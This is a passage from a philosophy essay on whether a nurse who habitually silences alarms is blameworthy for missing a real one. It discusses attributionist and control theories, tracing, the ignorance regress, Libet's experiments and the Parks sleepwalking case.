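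But a more thorough manipulator could change the judgements too. Miller, in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, describes Jason, a kind young man who devotes his life to charity. One night neuroscientists replace his values, and he wakes up believing that the world would be better without "weaklings". He remembers that he used to care about such people, and supposes that he has finally seen the truth about them. His new contempt reflects his new judgements and fits with his other attitudes. He would give it up if he saw sufficient reason to, but the neuroscientists have made sure that no reason will seem sufficient to him for a year.

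Smith can't exempt Jason from blame merely because Jason is unable to change his mind. Miller compares him with Kate, who believes so firmly in helping people in need that no amount of reflection could change her mind. She still seems to deserve credit for her conviction. So Smith's theory appears to imply that Jason is blameworthy when he wakes up. Miller finds this unacceptable and concludes that blame depends partly on how a person acquired her values. He thinks attributionists can accept this without requiring that she chose them.

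An attributionist could instead say of Jason what Adams says of the officer from the Hitler Youth, that his beliefs are now part of who he is, however he came by them. But Adams also suggests that a theory of responsibility might make an exception for hypnosis and for anything else that keeps a person from "being myself". Jason seems to fit that exception, because he was a kinder man the day before and the neuroscientists overrode that character. Miller's amendment therefore seems reasonable, but once a person's history counts, Harris and the officer can appeal to theirs, and attributionists have to explain why neuroscientists excuse a man when brutal parents or teachers do not.

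Years of false alarms changed the nurse, though nobody tampered with her. If they only dulled her response to the alarm, her inattention is like the hypnotised man's thought about Jones, and she may find it just as puzzling. If they gradually convinced her that the rare patient in trouble was not worth getting up for, she has a judgement to defend, and she acquired it in an ordinary way.

### Slips by people who care

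Some lapses seem to express no judgement. Suppose a father who would give his life for his baby daughter sets out to drive her to nursery on a morning when her mother would usually take her. She falls asleep in the back, and he takes his normal turning to the office and leaves her in the car all day. He forgot her because the turning was familiar and the car was quiet. It would be absurd to say he forgot because he did not think her important enough.

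Smith claims only that lapses *generally* reflect what people judge to be important, so she can treat the father as an exception. Then he is not responsible for forgetting his daughter, though he will probably blame himself for the rest of his life. Smith could explain his guilt as grief at having caused her death, which people can feel without having been at fault. That may be right, but many people, perhaps including a prosecutor, would disagree. Alternatively, she could insist that he made some hidden judgement, perhaps that driving to work needed no thought. This would protect the theory but make it nearly impossible to test, since we could always suppose such a judgement.

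Sher's view can hold the father responsible without denying that he loves his daughter, because his absent-mindedness and reliance on routine may well be part of what makes him who he is. But then he is blameworthy for a failure that shows nothing bad about how he regards her, and the question in Jotwell about what exactly we are blaming needs an answer. The father's case is therefore a difficulty for attributionism, which explains blame best when a lapse shows a lack of concern. When a lapse does not show this, attributionism has to excuse it or find another reason for blame.

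### How an act expresses an attitude

To tell these cases apart, we need to know what makes a lapse express an attitude. A person can have an attitude and a lapse that are unrelated, since a nurse may dislike a patient but miss his alarm only because builders are drilling next door. An attitude can also cause a lapse that doesn't express it. The father might have forgotten his daughter because he was so tired from lying awake worrying about her health. His love would then have caused him to forget her, but his forgetting would not express how much or how little he loved her.

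Smith's theory suggests a better test, which is whether the person would have noticed if she had judged the matter more important. But this test is too easy to meet, because the father would have remembered his daughter if he had been so anxious that he checked the back seat at every traffic light. The test should be whether he would have remembered her if he had cared as much as we can reasonably expect of a parent. He already cared that much and still forgot, so his forgetting doesn't express a lack of care.

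A single act can express an attitude. A nurse who once silenced an alarm out of spite showed contempt for the patient that night, even if she never felt it again. But a single lapse is usually poor evidence of an attitude, because it has too many other possible explanations. The best evidence comes from acts with few innocent explanations. If a patient's wife shouts for help and the nurse looks up, sighs and goes back to charting, that one act is strong evidence of the nurse's attitude.

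Repeated lapses help show what a person cares about when they rule out other explanations, such as tiredness. Suppose that a nurse who cares about her patients misses 2 in 100 alarms when she is rested and 40 in 100 on the fourth night of a run of shifts, while an indifferent nurse misses 40 in 100 on any night. Both are equally likely to miss an alarm on a fourth night, so even ten such misses are no evidence of which nurse we are watching. An alarm missed on a rested night is 20 times as likely if the nurse is indifferent, but each alarm she answers when rested is about 1.6 times as likely if she cares. If she answers ten alarms on rested nights and misses one, the evidence therefore still favours caring by about seven to one. If she answers ten and misses two, it favours indifference by about three to one, and with three misses by nearly sixty to one. These figures assume that each miss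 is independent of the others, which would be wrong if, say, all three happened while she was fetching a drug for another patient.

A pattern can also mislead. Every year George gives his wife carnations, which she dislikes, and Smith says the repetition shows how little importance he attaches to the occasion. One bunch would have shown much less. But after ten years he may be buying carnations from habit, without thinking about his wife, in which case the tenth bunch adds little to the evidence of the fifth. His failure in all that time to wonder whether she liked them is what counts against him.

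### An indifferent nurse and an exhausted one

Suppose two nurses each silence a real alarm without noticing. One is well rested and has stopped hearing the alarms because she doesn't much care what happens to her patients. The other is working her fourth night in a row to cover for sick colleagues, and on a normal shift she responds to every alarm.

Adams, Smith and Sher would all hold the indifferent nurse responsible. Her not noticing doesn't excuse her, because it is part of what they blame her for. Smith would probably excuse the exhausted nurse, who missed the alarm because she was tired, not because she gave her patients too little weight. We might still ask why she agreed to work that night, but she may have done so because the ward would otherwise have been unstaffed. Sher's verdict on her is less clear. Exhaustion is not one of the traits that make her who she is, but it may have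 led to the lapse only because she also tends to become absorbed in paperwork. Sher requires only that her traits combine to cause the failure, and doesn't specify how large a part they must play.

The nurse with the habit is unlike either of them. She silences alarms on rested nights too, so tiredness does not explain it, but so many false alarms might make even someone who cared a great deal stop noticing them. One way to find out whether she cared would have been to show her the yearly figures before anyone came to harm. If she had shrugged, we could reasonably have concluded that she didn't. If she had been appalled, and had then spent weeks catching her hand on its way to the button, the false alarms had probably trained the habit into her, with little involvement from her judgement. Her horror after the accident is weaker evidence, because the accident may have made her care more.

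Attributionists have a stronger case against the nurse for never having reviewed the habit. A single missed alarm may be a slip like the father's. It is much harder to believe that a nurse who cared enough about her patients would go several years without once wondering about the ones whose alarms were real. But if none of her colleagues wondered either, and the hospital never raised the matter, her failure to question the habit may reflect what everyone on the ward regarded as normal more than how much she cared.

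## Control theories and the search for an earlier choice

Control theorists focus more on the nurse's control than on how much she cared. On their view, a devoted nurse is to blame for silencing the alarm if she had enough control over what she did, and an indifferent nurse is not to blame if she had none, either then or earlier. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential theory of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They think a person can control an act she gives no thought to, and that when she lacks control at the time, we may look for control she had earlier.

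### Guidance control

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses two cars to distinguish two kinds of control. In the first, a driver turns right but could have turned left. The second car has faulty steering and would go right whichever way he turned the wheel. He doesn't know this, and he turns right as he did before. He could not have made the second car go left, but he still steered it, which he would not have done if he had had a seizure at the wheel. Fischer calls the power to make the car go another way *regulative control*, and the steering the driver does in both cars *guidance control*. He argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

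A person has guidance control over an act when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. By "mechanism" Fischer means, roughly, the way the act comes about, such as deliberation, habit or a neurosurgeon's interference. To test a mechanism, we hold it fixed and ask what the person would have done given good reason to act differently. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise such reasons, and *reactivity* is the capacity to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. The person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that makes sense to others and includes some moral reasons. But she need only act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, because they believe that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

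Suppose a doctor warns the nurse at the start of her shift that the man in bed six may get worse. If she then gets up whenever his alarm sounds, without having to remind herself, her habit responds to reasons. If she silences his alarms with all the others, that does not prove the habit unresponsive, since a stronger reason might have made her get up. But if nothing about a patient ever affected whether she silenced the alarm, the habit would lack even receptivity.

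The result also depends on how we describe the mechanism. If it is habit in general, it responds to reasons all day, for example when the nurse steps round a wet patch on the floor without thinking. If it is the habit of silencing alarms while writing, it may respond to very little. Fischer relies on our intuitions about when two acts come from the same mechanism, but he claims only that we have them about clear cases, and the nurse's case is not clear.

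Responsiveness is not sufficient, because someone could make a person respond to reasons by secretly stimulating her brain. The mechanism must also be her own. Fischer and Ravizza say that she makes it her own by *taking responsibility* for it. To do so, she must see that her choices affect the world and accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for what she does in this way. She must also base these beliefs on evidence, as children do when they learn from their parents' reactions what people will hold against them.

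According to Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, a person takes responsibility by seeing herself as the agent of whatever behaviour a certain kind of process produces. She does not have to consider each act. The nurse never took responsibility for silencing this particular alarm, but like most adults she presumably accepted long ago that people may blame her for what she does out of habit. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, see no reason why a mechanism of "nondeliberative habit" could not be both the agent's own and moderately responsive to reasons. This is the clearest account in the modern literature of how responsibility for a standing policy can extend to the separate acts that come from it.

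The ownership condition has the awkward consequence that a person seems able to escape responsibility by accepting a philosophical argument. A man whom Strawson has persuaded that nobody ever deserves blame does not regard himself as a fair target for it, so he seems not to own his mechanisms.

*Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* (Taylor 2010) argues that guidance control is not enough for direct responsibility. In one example, Samantha, on her way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, walks past a man slumped in a doorway. She would have stopped if someone had not just told her that she was late. If she learned this, she would be shocked and would not identify with what she did. Taylor concludes that she is not directly responsible, though she may meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. The nurse might be just as shocked to learn how years of false alarms had affected her.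 But shock at the cause of one's act seems too easy an excuse, and being in a hurry is a common and rather poor reason for neglecting people. The nurse also had years to discover what was influencing her, far longer than the few minutes Samantha had.

Even if the nurse had guidance control when she pressed the button, she might not be responsible for pressing it. Fischer also thinks a responsible person must know enough about what she is doing, and the nurse did not notice that anything had sounded.

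### The drunk driver and Jeff the Jerk

Fischer and Tognazzini describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and drives home. His reflexes are so slow that he cannot avoid running over a pedestrian. We blame him anyway, because he could have stayed sober and everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers. The lawmakers Aristotle describes punished drunk offenders for a similar reason. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains why many theorists of reasons-responsiveness add tracing to their accounts. A drunk driver lacks the capacities these theorists require for responsibility, so they have to look for an earlier time when he had them.

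Tracing succeeds only if Dan controlled whether he got drunk and could have foreseen what might follow. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, contrasts drunk drivers with a motorist whose judgement fails because of an unknown side effect of a new medicine. The motorist also took something that made him dangerous, but he had no warning that it could.

Some philosophers think we can explain these cases without tracing. Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully accounts for the driver's responsibility (reported in Flummer 2016, *In Defense of Tracing*). Andrew Khoury holds that people are never blameworthy for the consequences of their acts, and that a bad consequence matters only as evidence of the person's attitude when she acted. On Khoury's view, Dan is no more blameworthy than a guest who drank as much, drove home the same way and met nobody, and the nurse is no more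 blameworthy than a colleague with the same habit whose patients all recovered. This will appeal to anyone who dislikes blaming people for bad luck. Shabo objects that it does not cover a drunk man's decision to drive. That decision results from his drinking, but it is also a choice with an attitude behind it, and we seem to need tracing to explain why we blame him for it.

Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that many of the cases that seem to need tracing do not meet the foresight requirement. His best-known example is Jeff the Jerk. At 15, Jeff decides that the boys who succeed with girls are mostly rude and inconsiderate. He sets out to become like them, and within a school year he succeeds. In middle age, as a manager, he has to tell some long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs, and he does it rudely and without considering their feelings.

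Vargas supposes that Jeff can no longer help being like this. Jeff still seems blameworthy, so a tracing theorist will trace his responsibility to the plan he made at 15. But at that age he could not have foreseen that the plan would lead him to humiliate these employees. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise our view of what people need to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

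### How much Jeff had to foresee

Fischer and Tognazzini first doubt that Jeff lacks control in middle age. Acting unreflectively is compatible with guidance control, and we usually blame people for rudeness because we assume they could overcome it. This is a good answer for most rude managers, but Vargas can reply that his Jeff is in a worse state. Shabo develops the example by supposing that Jeff has damaged his own moral sensitivity so badly that he can no longer appreciate a wide range of moral reasons.

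They then grant that Jeff lacks control, and ask what exactly he had to foresee. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Jeff dismisses these employees, on this day and in this manner.
- Jeff dismisses some employees somewhere in a despicable manner because of his character.
- Jeff treats some people badly at some time because of his character.

A 15-year-old boy could not be expected to foresee either of the first two, but he could foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk. Fischer and Tognazzini think tracing requires only this. People who choose to get drunk don't know in detail what they will do that evening either, and we still hold them responsible for it.

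This coarse version of foresight works for Jeff as Vargas first describes him, but it needs a limit, because everyone can foresee that they will offend somebody one day. Fischer and Tognazzini accept that people may be responsible for such offences without being blameworthy for them, which makes their conclusion about Jeff weaker than it looked. A better limit would require that the person could foresee the kind of harm that made her earlier conduct objectionable. Jeff meets this condition, because treating people badly is what was wrong with his plan, but someone who takes a job in a shop and accidentally offends a customer years later does not.

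Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested a version of Jeff who thinks he is only becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should have expected to treat people badly, whatever he called it. This answer is less convincing because Jeff may have had little evidence that he was hurting anyone. In the story, his parents attribute his rudeness to his age, and the responses he cares about are mostly favourable.

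Shabo raises a more general difficulty. The reply depends on Jeff's having *decided* to become a certain way, but many people acquire bad traits without any pivotal moment at which they ought to have seen the danger. As a compromise, Shabo suggests that a person can be blameworthy for the cumulative effect of what she freely did over several years, even if she could not have foreseen it at any particular time. He calls this an "untraceable responsibility transmission" and does not claim to know whether the idea will succeed. As it stands, the idea gives the verdict we want about such people but does not explain why it is fair.

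The nurse never decided to become careless, so the reply about Jeff does not carry over to her directly. She has more in common with another of Vargas's characters, Ruben, who always greets his four-year-old niece by tossing her lightly in the air. One day he comes home excited from a football match, having had a few beers. He throws her harder than usual and fails to catch her, and she breaks her leg. Vargas says Ruben could not have foreseen this, partly because he threw her out of habit. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that tossing a child in the air is risky, and that Ruben surely knew this when he began the habit. He needed to foresee only that he might drop her, not that he would do so that day. They add that "might" has to mean more than a bare possibility.

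One alarm in 400 is far more than a bare possibility to someone who hears thousands of alarms a year. So the version of the reply that works for the nurse relies on her general knowledge of a continuing risk and does not require a pivotal decision. But Ruben knew he was tossing his niece in the air, while the nurse, who knew that some alarms were real, may not have known how often she was silencing them without looking.

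### The regress of ignorance

If the nurse did not know what she had started doing, her ignorance may excuse her. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that this excuse covers far more of what people do than we suppose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their position *strong internalism* and illustrates part of it with a pilot who begins to take off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds an aircraft's controls still on the ground. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

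1. Someone who does wrong without realising that it is wrong is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for her ignorance. So the pilot is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing that the lock was on.
2. Nobody can come to know something just by deciding to. So the pilot can be blameworthy for her ignorance only because of something that she earlier did or failed to do, such as skipping a checklist.
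3. Skipping the checklist makes her ignorance blameworthy only if she was blameworthy for skipping it.
4. If she did not realise that it was wrong to skip it, step 1 applies again, and we have to look for something still earlier.
5. So the search can end only with something that she did while consciously believing that she ought not to do it.
6. People rarely do such things, and more rarely still in a way that leads to their later ignorance.
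7. So people are rarely blameworthy for the wrongs they do in ignorance.

Unlike Strawson's regress, this one can end, because people sometimes knowingly act against their judgement. But Zimmerman and Levy think it is rare for someone to see that she ought to take a precaution against ignorance and decide not to. Rosen stresses how hard it is to tell when someone has acted against her judgement. She looks much like a person who loses confidence in her judgement at the last moment and persuades herself that the other course is just as reasonable. Often she cannot tell the difference herself, especially years afterwards. So Rosen concludes that we are rarely justified in blaming people for what they do in ignorance, even if some of them deserve it.

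To blame the nurse, we would have to find an occasion when she thought "I ought to get up and look" but stayed in her chair, realising that this might lead her to stop noticing alarms. Perhaps there was such a moment in her second winter. But it seems strange that her responsibility for the patient's injury should depend on a moment when she was tired, which nobody remembers, and hardly at all on the years that followed.

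One way to weaken the argument is to drop the word "consciously" from step 5. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that a woman who believes it is wrong to get drunk may be to blame for drinking her third gin and tonic even if she is not thinking of that belief at the time. The nurse believed that nurses should check alarms, so on Haji's view she may have been blameworthy for silencing many of them over the years, as long as she knew at some level that she was doing so. Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could reach by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a belief she does not have in mind.

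### Past opportunities and the forgotten milk

Most other attempts to stop the regress concern things that people forget to do. Douskos thinks that habitual acts raise the same difficulty and suggests applying these attempts to habits too. The nurse's case supports him, because when she pressed the button out of habit she also failed to look at the patient.

In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless propose a new kind of tracing, which requires only that the person once had an opportunity to avoid the lapse and was aware in a general way of the risk. She need not have consciously turned the opportunity down. They reject what they call *decision tracing*, which requires that responsibility for a lapse go back to an earlier exercise of conscious agency. The nurse had such an opportunity whenever she trained a newcomer, since it would have taken her only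 a moment to ask whether she still checked every alarm herself.

It is hard to say how specific this awareness must be. The father who left his daughter in the car knew that people, himself included, forget things. If that is enough for blame, we will have to blame nearly everyone for nearly every lapse. If he had to be aware that he in particular might forget a sleeping child, he is probably excused. By that stricter standard, the nurse is to blame only if she had some inkling that she was the sort of nurse who might ignore a real alarm.

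In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Clarke thinks it is sometimes a mistake to look for an earlier choice at all. In his example, his wife phones to say they are out of milk, and he promises to buy some on the way home. While driving, he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, passes the shop and arrives without the milk. He did nothing wrong beforehand. He usually remembers such things, so setting an alarm on his phone would have been almost compulsive, and he often thinks about work in the car without ill effect. He does not lack concern for his wife, either. Clarke still thinks she would be right to blame him a little.

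Clarke explains this by a standard that is fitted to the individual. A person is blameworthy for an omission that she is unaware of if she meets three conditions:

- She has the ordinary capacities of a morally responsible adult.
- She was free in failing to act, which includes having the ability and the opportunity to do what she omitted.
- Her lack of awareness fell below a cognitive standard that applied to her, given her own abilities and her situation.

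Clarke could have bought the milk, because he could have remembered to. He almost always remembers such plans, and no accident or terrible news distracted him. He does not claim that he had a duty to remember, since people do not remember things at will. He also denies that the standard is a mere ideal. If he had had a poor memory, remembering would still have been ideal, but forgetting would not have put him below the standard.

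On this view the regress never starts, because someone can be blameworthy for a lapse without being blameworthy for anything earlier. Clarke says he designed his view to avoid the sceptical conclusion. He thinks that if a few plausible principles imply that so many of our everyday judgements are wrong, we have reason to distrust the principles. That is a fair point, but a sceptic can reply that people were once just as confident in blaming each other for many things we now excuse.

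If Clarke's standard depends on the nurse's present abilities, then, surprisingly, the more ingrained her bad habit becomes, the less we can blame her for acting from it. Clarke's own excellent record shows that he could have remembered the milk, but the nurse's recent record suggests that she could hardly have noticed the alarm, since by now she silences almost all of them without thinking. Clarke could answer that she still has the general ability to notice alarms, as she proved every night in her first months. But the more general the ability is, the weaker the evidence it gives that she could have used it that night. Her case differs from Clarke's because her habit worked that night exactly as it always did, while his forgetting was a single failure of a memory that usually works.

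### Vigilance

Clarke's standard also doesn't explain why falling below a cognitive standard should make anyone *morally* blameworthy, since forgetting a telephone number falls below one too. In *Vigilance and Control*, Samuel Murray and the same Manuel Vargas who raised the trouble with tracing try to fill this gap. Their central example is Randy, who forgets to buy a friend some bourbon, much as Clarke forgot the milk.

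Murray and Vargas begin with the limits of attention. Nobody can consider everything, so the brain handles most things with fast, habitual responses. A slower system monitors these for conflicts with a person's other aims and overrides them when necessary. As Randy nears the shop, his automatic response is to keep walking to work. He will stop only if the slower system detects a conflict with his plan to buy bourbon. Such processes support what Murray and Vargas call *vigilance*, the capacity to become consciously aware of considerations that matter to what one is doing. Asking whether Randy controls this system threatens another regress. They answer that the system is itself part of his control, so it needs no further controller.

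On their view, a person is culpable for a lapse if she had this capacity and failed to meet a reasonable demand to use it. Such demands come from her commitments to other people, which give a lapse its moral significance. Randy is at fault because he owes his friend some attention. They contrast him with Faye, who has lost her job and needs money for her family. She walks past a shop where she would have won a large prize as the millionth customer if she had gone in. She has commitments too, but she could not have learned about the prize from anything on the street.

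The nurse is much more like Randy than Faye. The alarm was meant to alert her to what she needed to know, and attending to patients is a large part of her job. But when 399 alarms in 400 are false, it may be unreasonable to demand that she listen to every one as if it were her first. It is more reasonable to demand a habit that requires less vigilance. If she had trained herself to look at the bed before reaching for the button, she could have kept her patients fairly safe even when her mind was elsewhere. She therefore owed them occasional attention to her habit more than fresh attention to every alarm.

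### A duty to review one's habits

Fischer and Tognazzini's discussion of Smith's example of forgetting a friend's birthday helps show what such a duty would involve. They agree with Smith that responsibility need not trace back to a choice, but they think it must trace back to some exercise of control, which can be an omission, such as failing to take a precaution. They think that if Smith had put the date in her calendar, set up an email reminder and stuck a note on her bathroom mirror, but had still forgotten, her friend could not blame her.

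We can imagine a similarly careful nurse who, after a few years on the ward, works out how many real alarms she must be missing, resolves always to look first, and asks a colleague to watch her for a month. A year later, on an ordinary night, she silences a real alarm without noticing. Her press is exactly like the other nurse's, but most of us would blame her much less, if at all, because she reviewed her habit.

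The duty to review habits has to be limited, because nobody could review them all, and trying to would leave little attention for anything else. It is reasonable to expect people to review habits that can seriously injure others, at least when something prompts them to, such as a near miss, new equipment or a trainee who asks why they do it like that. The nurse could have reviewed her habit in a few minutes with a little arithmetic.

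Zimmerman and Rosen would point out that she probably never realised she ought to review her habit, so the regress applies to this omission too. It does, if we accept their first step. But the replies to them are stronger here than they were about the press. Years of false alarms may have destroyed her ability to notice an alarm while writing, but she could still think about her work on a quiet afternoon, so Clarke's standard applies to her failure to review the habit, and the earlier difficulty does not arise. Nelkin and Rickless can point to the trainees. On Murray and Vargas's account, the demand comes from her commitment to her patients, and she could meet it with very little effort.

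If she is to blame for not reviewing the habit, coarse foresight connects that failure to the night of the accident, because she could have foreseen that she would eventually ignore someone who needed her. She is then derivatively responsible for silencing the real alarm, though she was unaware of doing it. The connection holds only if a review would have made a difference. If she would have resolved to look first but slipped back within a week, as people often do, her failure to review the habit does not explain the harm. We could get some idea of whether a review would have helped by finding out whether other nurses who tried to change the same habit succeeded.

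## Whether the agent must be aware of what she is doing

On the tracing view, the nurse is responsible for silencing the real alarm only because of something she failed to do earlier. To hold her directly responsible, we would have to accept that a person can be responsible for an act she doesn't know she is performing. Some neuroscientists have suggested that nearly all acts are like this to some degree, because people become aware of deciding to act only after their brains have begun to prepare the movement.

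### Libet's experiment

The best-known evidence comes from the American physiologist Benjamin Libet. He studied the *readiness potential*, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that begins up to a second or more before a voluntary movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues asked six students to flick their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and encouraged them to let the urge come without planning. Meanwhile the students watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds. After each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, which the researchers averaged over 40 movements at a time. They could not use much of one student's data because her signals were too weak.

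On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish when all 40 movements in a series had felt spontaneous, and about 800 milliseconds before it when the students had planned some of the movements. To check how well the students could time an experience, the researchers also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random moments. The students reported these about 50 milliseconds too early. If they made the same error about their wishes, the wishes came about 50 milliseconds later than they reported.

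Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. Their experiment does not support the further claim, made by others, that conscious choices never cause what people do. Libet and colleagues pointed out that 150 to 200 milliseconds remained in which a person could consciously veto the movement, and the students who took part said that they had sometimes suppressed an urge. Libet and colleagues also wrote that their evidence did not exclude conscious control of acts that people deliberate about first.

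### Schurger's accumulator

In 2012 the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that no decision takes place when the readiness potential begins. Activity in the brain rises and falls at random all the time. On their model, a person who has agreed to move at some point, but has no reason to prefer one moment to another, moves when these fluctuations happen to cross a threshold. In its simplest form, the activity *x* changes in each short step of time Δt by

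(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a weak, constant push towards moving, k is a leak that pulls high activity back down, c is the size of the noise, and ξ is a new random number at each step. Without noise, the activity would settle at I/k. If the threshold is slightly higher, the person moves only when several upward fluctuations come close together.

The model explains why the average recording shows a slow rise. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and look backwards, so they select only stretches in which activity was on its way to the threshold. If someone recorded the height of the sea only in the minutes before a wave came over the harbour wall, the average would also rise gradually, though no one had decided beforehand to flood the harbour. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* reports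 that the model fits brain recordings from spontaneous movement tasks well. Real brain noise is more complex than the model's, since activity at one moment depends on activity at earlier moments, and Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, extended the model to allow for that.

Libet and colleagues had anticipated a model like this and replied that something must still start pushing the activity towards the threshold when the readiness potential begins. But in Schurger's model the push can be there from the start of each trial, because the person has already agreed to move, so nothing special has to happen when the average starts to rise.

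A later experiment supports this reading. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they wanted. If a tone sounded first, as it did on about half the trials, the students had to stop themselves from pressing and say whether they had already been preparing to. Earlier researchers had found a readiness potential before such tones when people said they were preparing. Gavenas and colleagues found it only on trials where the tone came so late that the student pressed the key anyway. When they counted those trials as cases of preparation, they reproduced the earlier result. So the early part of the signal does not seem to mark the start of a conscious intention. This is one small study, with usable brain signals from 20 people, and it may not rule out a rival model on which activity climbs steadily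 at a speed that varies from trial to trial.

### A third of a second and a whole habit

*The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, argues that Libet's subjects had consciously decided to move well before any readiness potential appeared, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. This seems right, and it makes them more like Owens's runner than like people making a fresh choice, because they had agreed to flick their fingers from time to time and each flick carried out that plan. Even if Libet was right about when each flick began, he showed only that a person can carry out a conscious policy without consciously starting each act.

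The nurse had no such plan, and her act differs from a flick of the finger in almost every other way. *Action fluency and conscious intention*, published in August 2026, repeats a definition on which an act is volitional when the person is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside her immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Libet's subjects moved consciously and spontaneously, but for hardly any reason. The nurse pressed the button because an alarm sounded, and she wasn't conscious of pressing it, so her act had at most one of these features, which is that it served a goal.

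It also doesn't help her critics if Schurger is right and Libet wrong, because they disagree about what happens in the second before a movement that the person knows she is about to make. The nurse never became aware of her movement at all, so she had no urge that she could have vetoed. She could, however, have changed her habit in the preceding years. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) similarly answers Libet by treating freedom as a process that takes place over time.

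### R v Parks

Courts have had to decide how to treat people who act without awareness. On 24 May 1987, Ken Parks got up after falling asleep in front of the television, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres from his home in Pickering, Ontario, to his parents-in-law's house. He let himself in with a key he had brought, choked his father-in-law unconscious, and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed some people. He seemed to notice only there that he had severely injured his own hands.

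Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of it, and two overnight sleep recordings showed abnormal sleep. He was under great stress at the time, had got on well with his parents-in-law, and could remember only fragments of what had happened. The jury acquitted him, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in *R v Parks*. The court accepted that this was non-insane automatism, which leads to a full acquittal. If it had classed his sleepwalking as a disease of the mind, the proper verdict would have been insanity.

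Sleepwalkers can do complicated things. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, repeats the story of a woman who took a sleeping pill, got out of bed and logged on to her email. In six minutes she sent three messages inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day, and afterwards she remembered nothing. Parks drove a car through the streets, which is more complicated than pressing a button, as the nurse did. So we can't explain why he has an excuse and she may not by saying that his behaviour was too simple to count as action.

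### Why sleepwalking excuses and habit usually does not

In *Doing without deliberation*, Levy and Bayne (2004) call Parks's behaviour *automatistic* and a practised driver's behaviour on a familiar road *automatic*. The driver is awake and could say where she is going, but she isn't conscious of each turn of the wheel. They also distinguish global automatisms, such as sleepwalking, from local ones. In anarchic hand syndrome, for example, a fully conscious person watches her hand reach for a cup and may have to hold that hand down with the other.

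People can be responsible for acts they did not deliberate about, so Parks's lack of deliberation does not by itself excuse him. Levy and Bayne describe a man who swerves into an embankment to avoid a child, and another who pockets a fifty-dollar note that a stranger has dropped. Both act before they have had time to think, but we still praise the driver and blame the thief. Parks also acted out of character, but Levy and Bayne do not think this is why he is excused, because a sleepwalker with a history of violence would have the same excuse.

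They conclude that Parks lacked a kind of control that habitual agents keep. A practised driver doesn't monitor each movement, but she is ready to take over, and she starts to attend to her driving if the road is suddenly icy. When something obstructs a sleepwalker, he becomes confused and carries on without waking up to reconsider, and the obstruction may even make him violent. Parks carried on even though his mother-in-law begged him to stop. By contrast, the nurse would presumably have got up at once if a colleague had shouted "That one's real!"

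This explains why nobody would treat the nurse like a sleepwalker, but it doesn't show that she could have stopped herself that night. The driver stops driving by habit when the road turns icy because she still notices ice. The nurse would still have responded to other interruptions, but the patient needed her to respond to the alarm, and she had formed a habit of ignoring it.

The nurse had another kind of control, however. People who act from habit can often decide in advance what will start or stop a routine, which gives them some control over acts they later perform without noticing. A driver who is about to pass a school can tell herself to watch for children, and a minute later she brakes for one without thinking. The nurse could have practised looking at the bed before she reached for the button. Such preparation won't help the driver if a child runs out too late for anyone to stop,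 or if she could avoid him only by swerving onto a crowded pavement.

A sleepwalker can do much less, because he can put obstacles in the way of his routine but can't change it. If Parks had known that he drove in his sleep, he could have given someone his car keys every night, and we would blame him if he hadn't bothered. But telling himself at bedtime to stop if anyone pleaded with him would not have worked.

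Being able to set a habit in advance is of little use to someone who has no idea that the habit needs changing. But the nurse knew that some alarms were real, so her control over the routine gives us a reason to blame her for leaving it as it was, though not yet for the press as a separate wrong.

### Levy's consciousness thesis

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy went further and argued that a person is directly responsible for an act only if she is conscious of at least some of the facts that make it morally good or bad. He calls this the *consciousness thesis*. Under this thesis, the nurse has the same excuse as Parks for the act itself, even though she was awake.

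By "consciousness", Levy means having information available for use, not the way an experience feels. Information is available in his sense only if ordinary cues are enough to bring it to mind and it is shaping what the person thinks or does. He imagines a woman who has forgotten her wedding anniversary and arranged to go out with friends. As she dresses, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date influences her choice, but it isn't available to her in the required sense, because she has walked past the wedding photographs all week without remembering. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also assumes that moral agents need available information, but denies that they need felt experience.

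Caruso sets out Levy's argument for the thesis, which runs roughly as follows:

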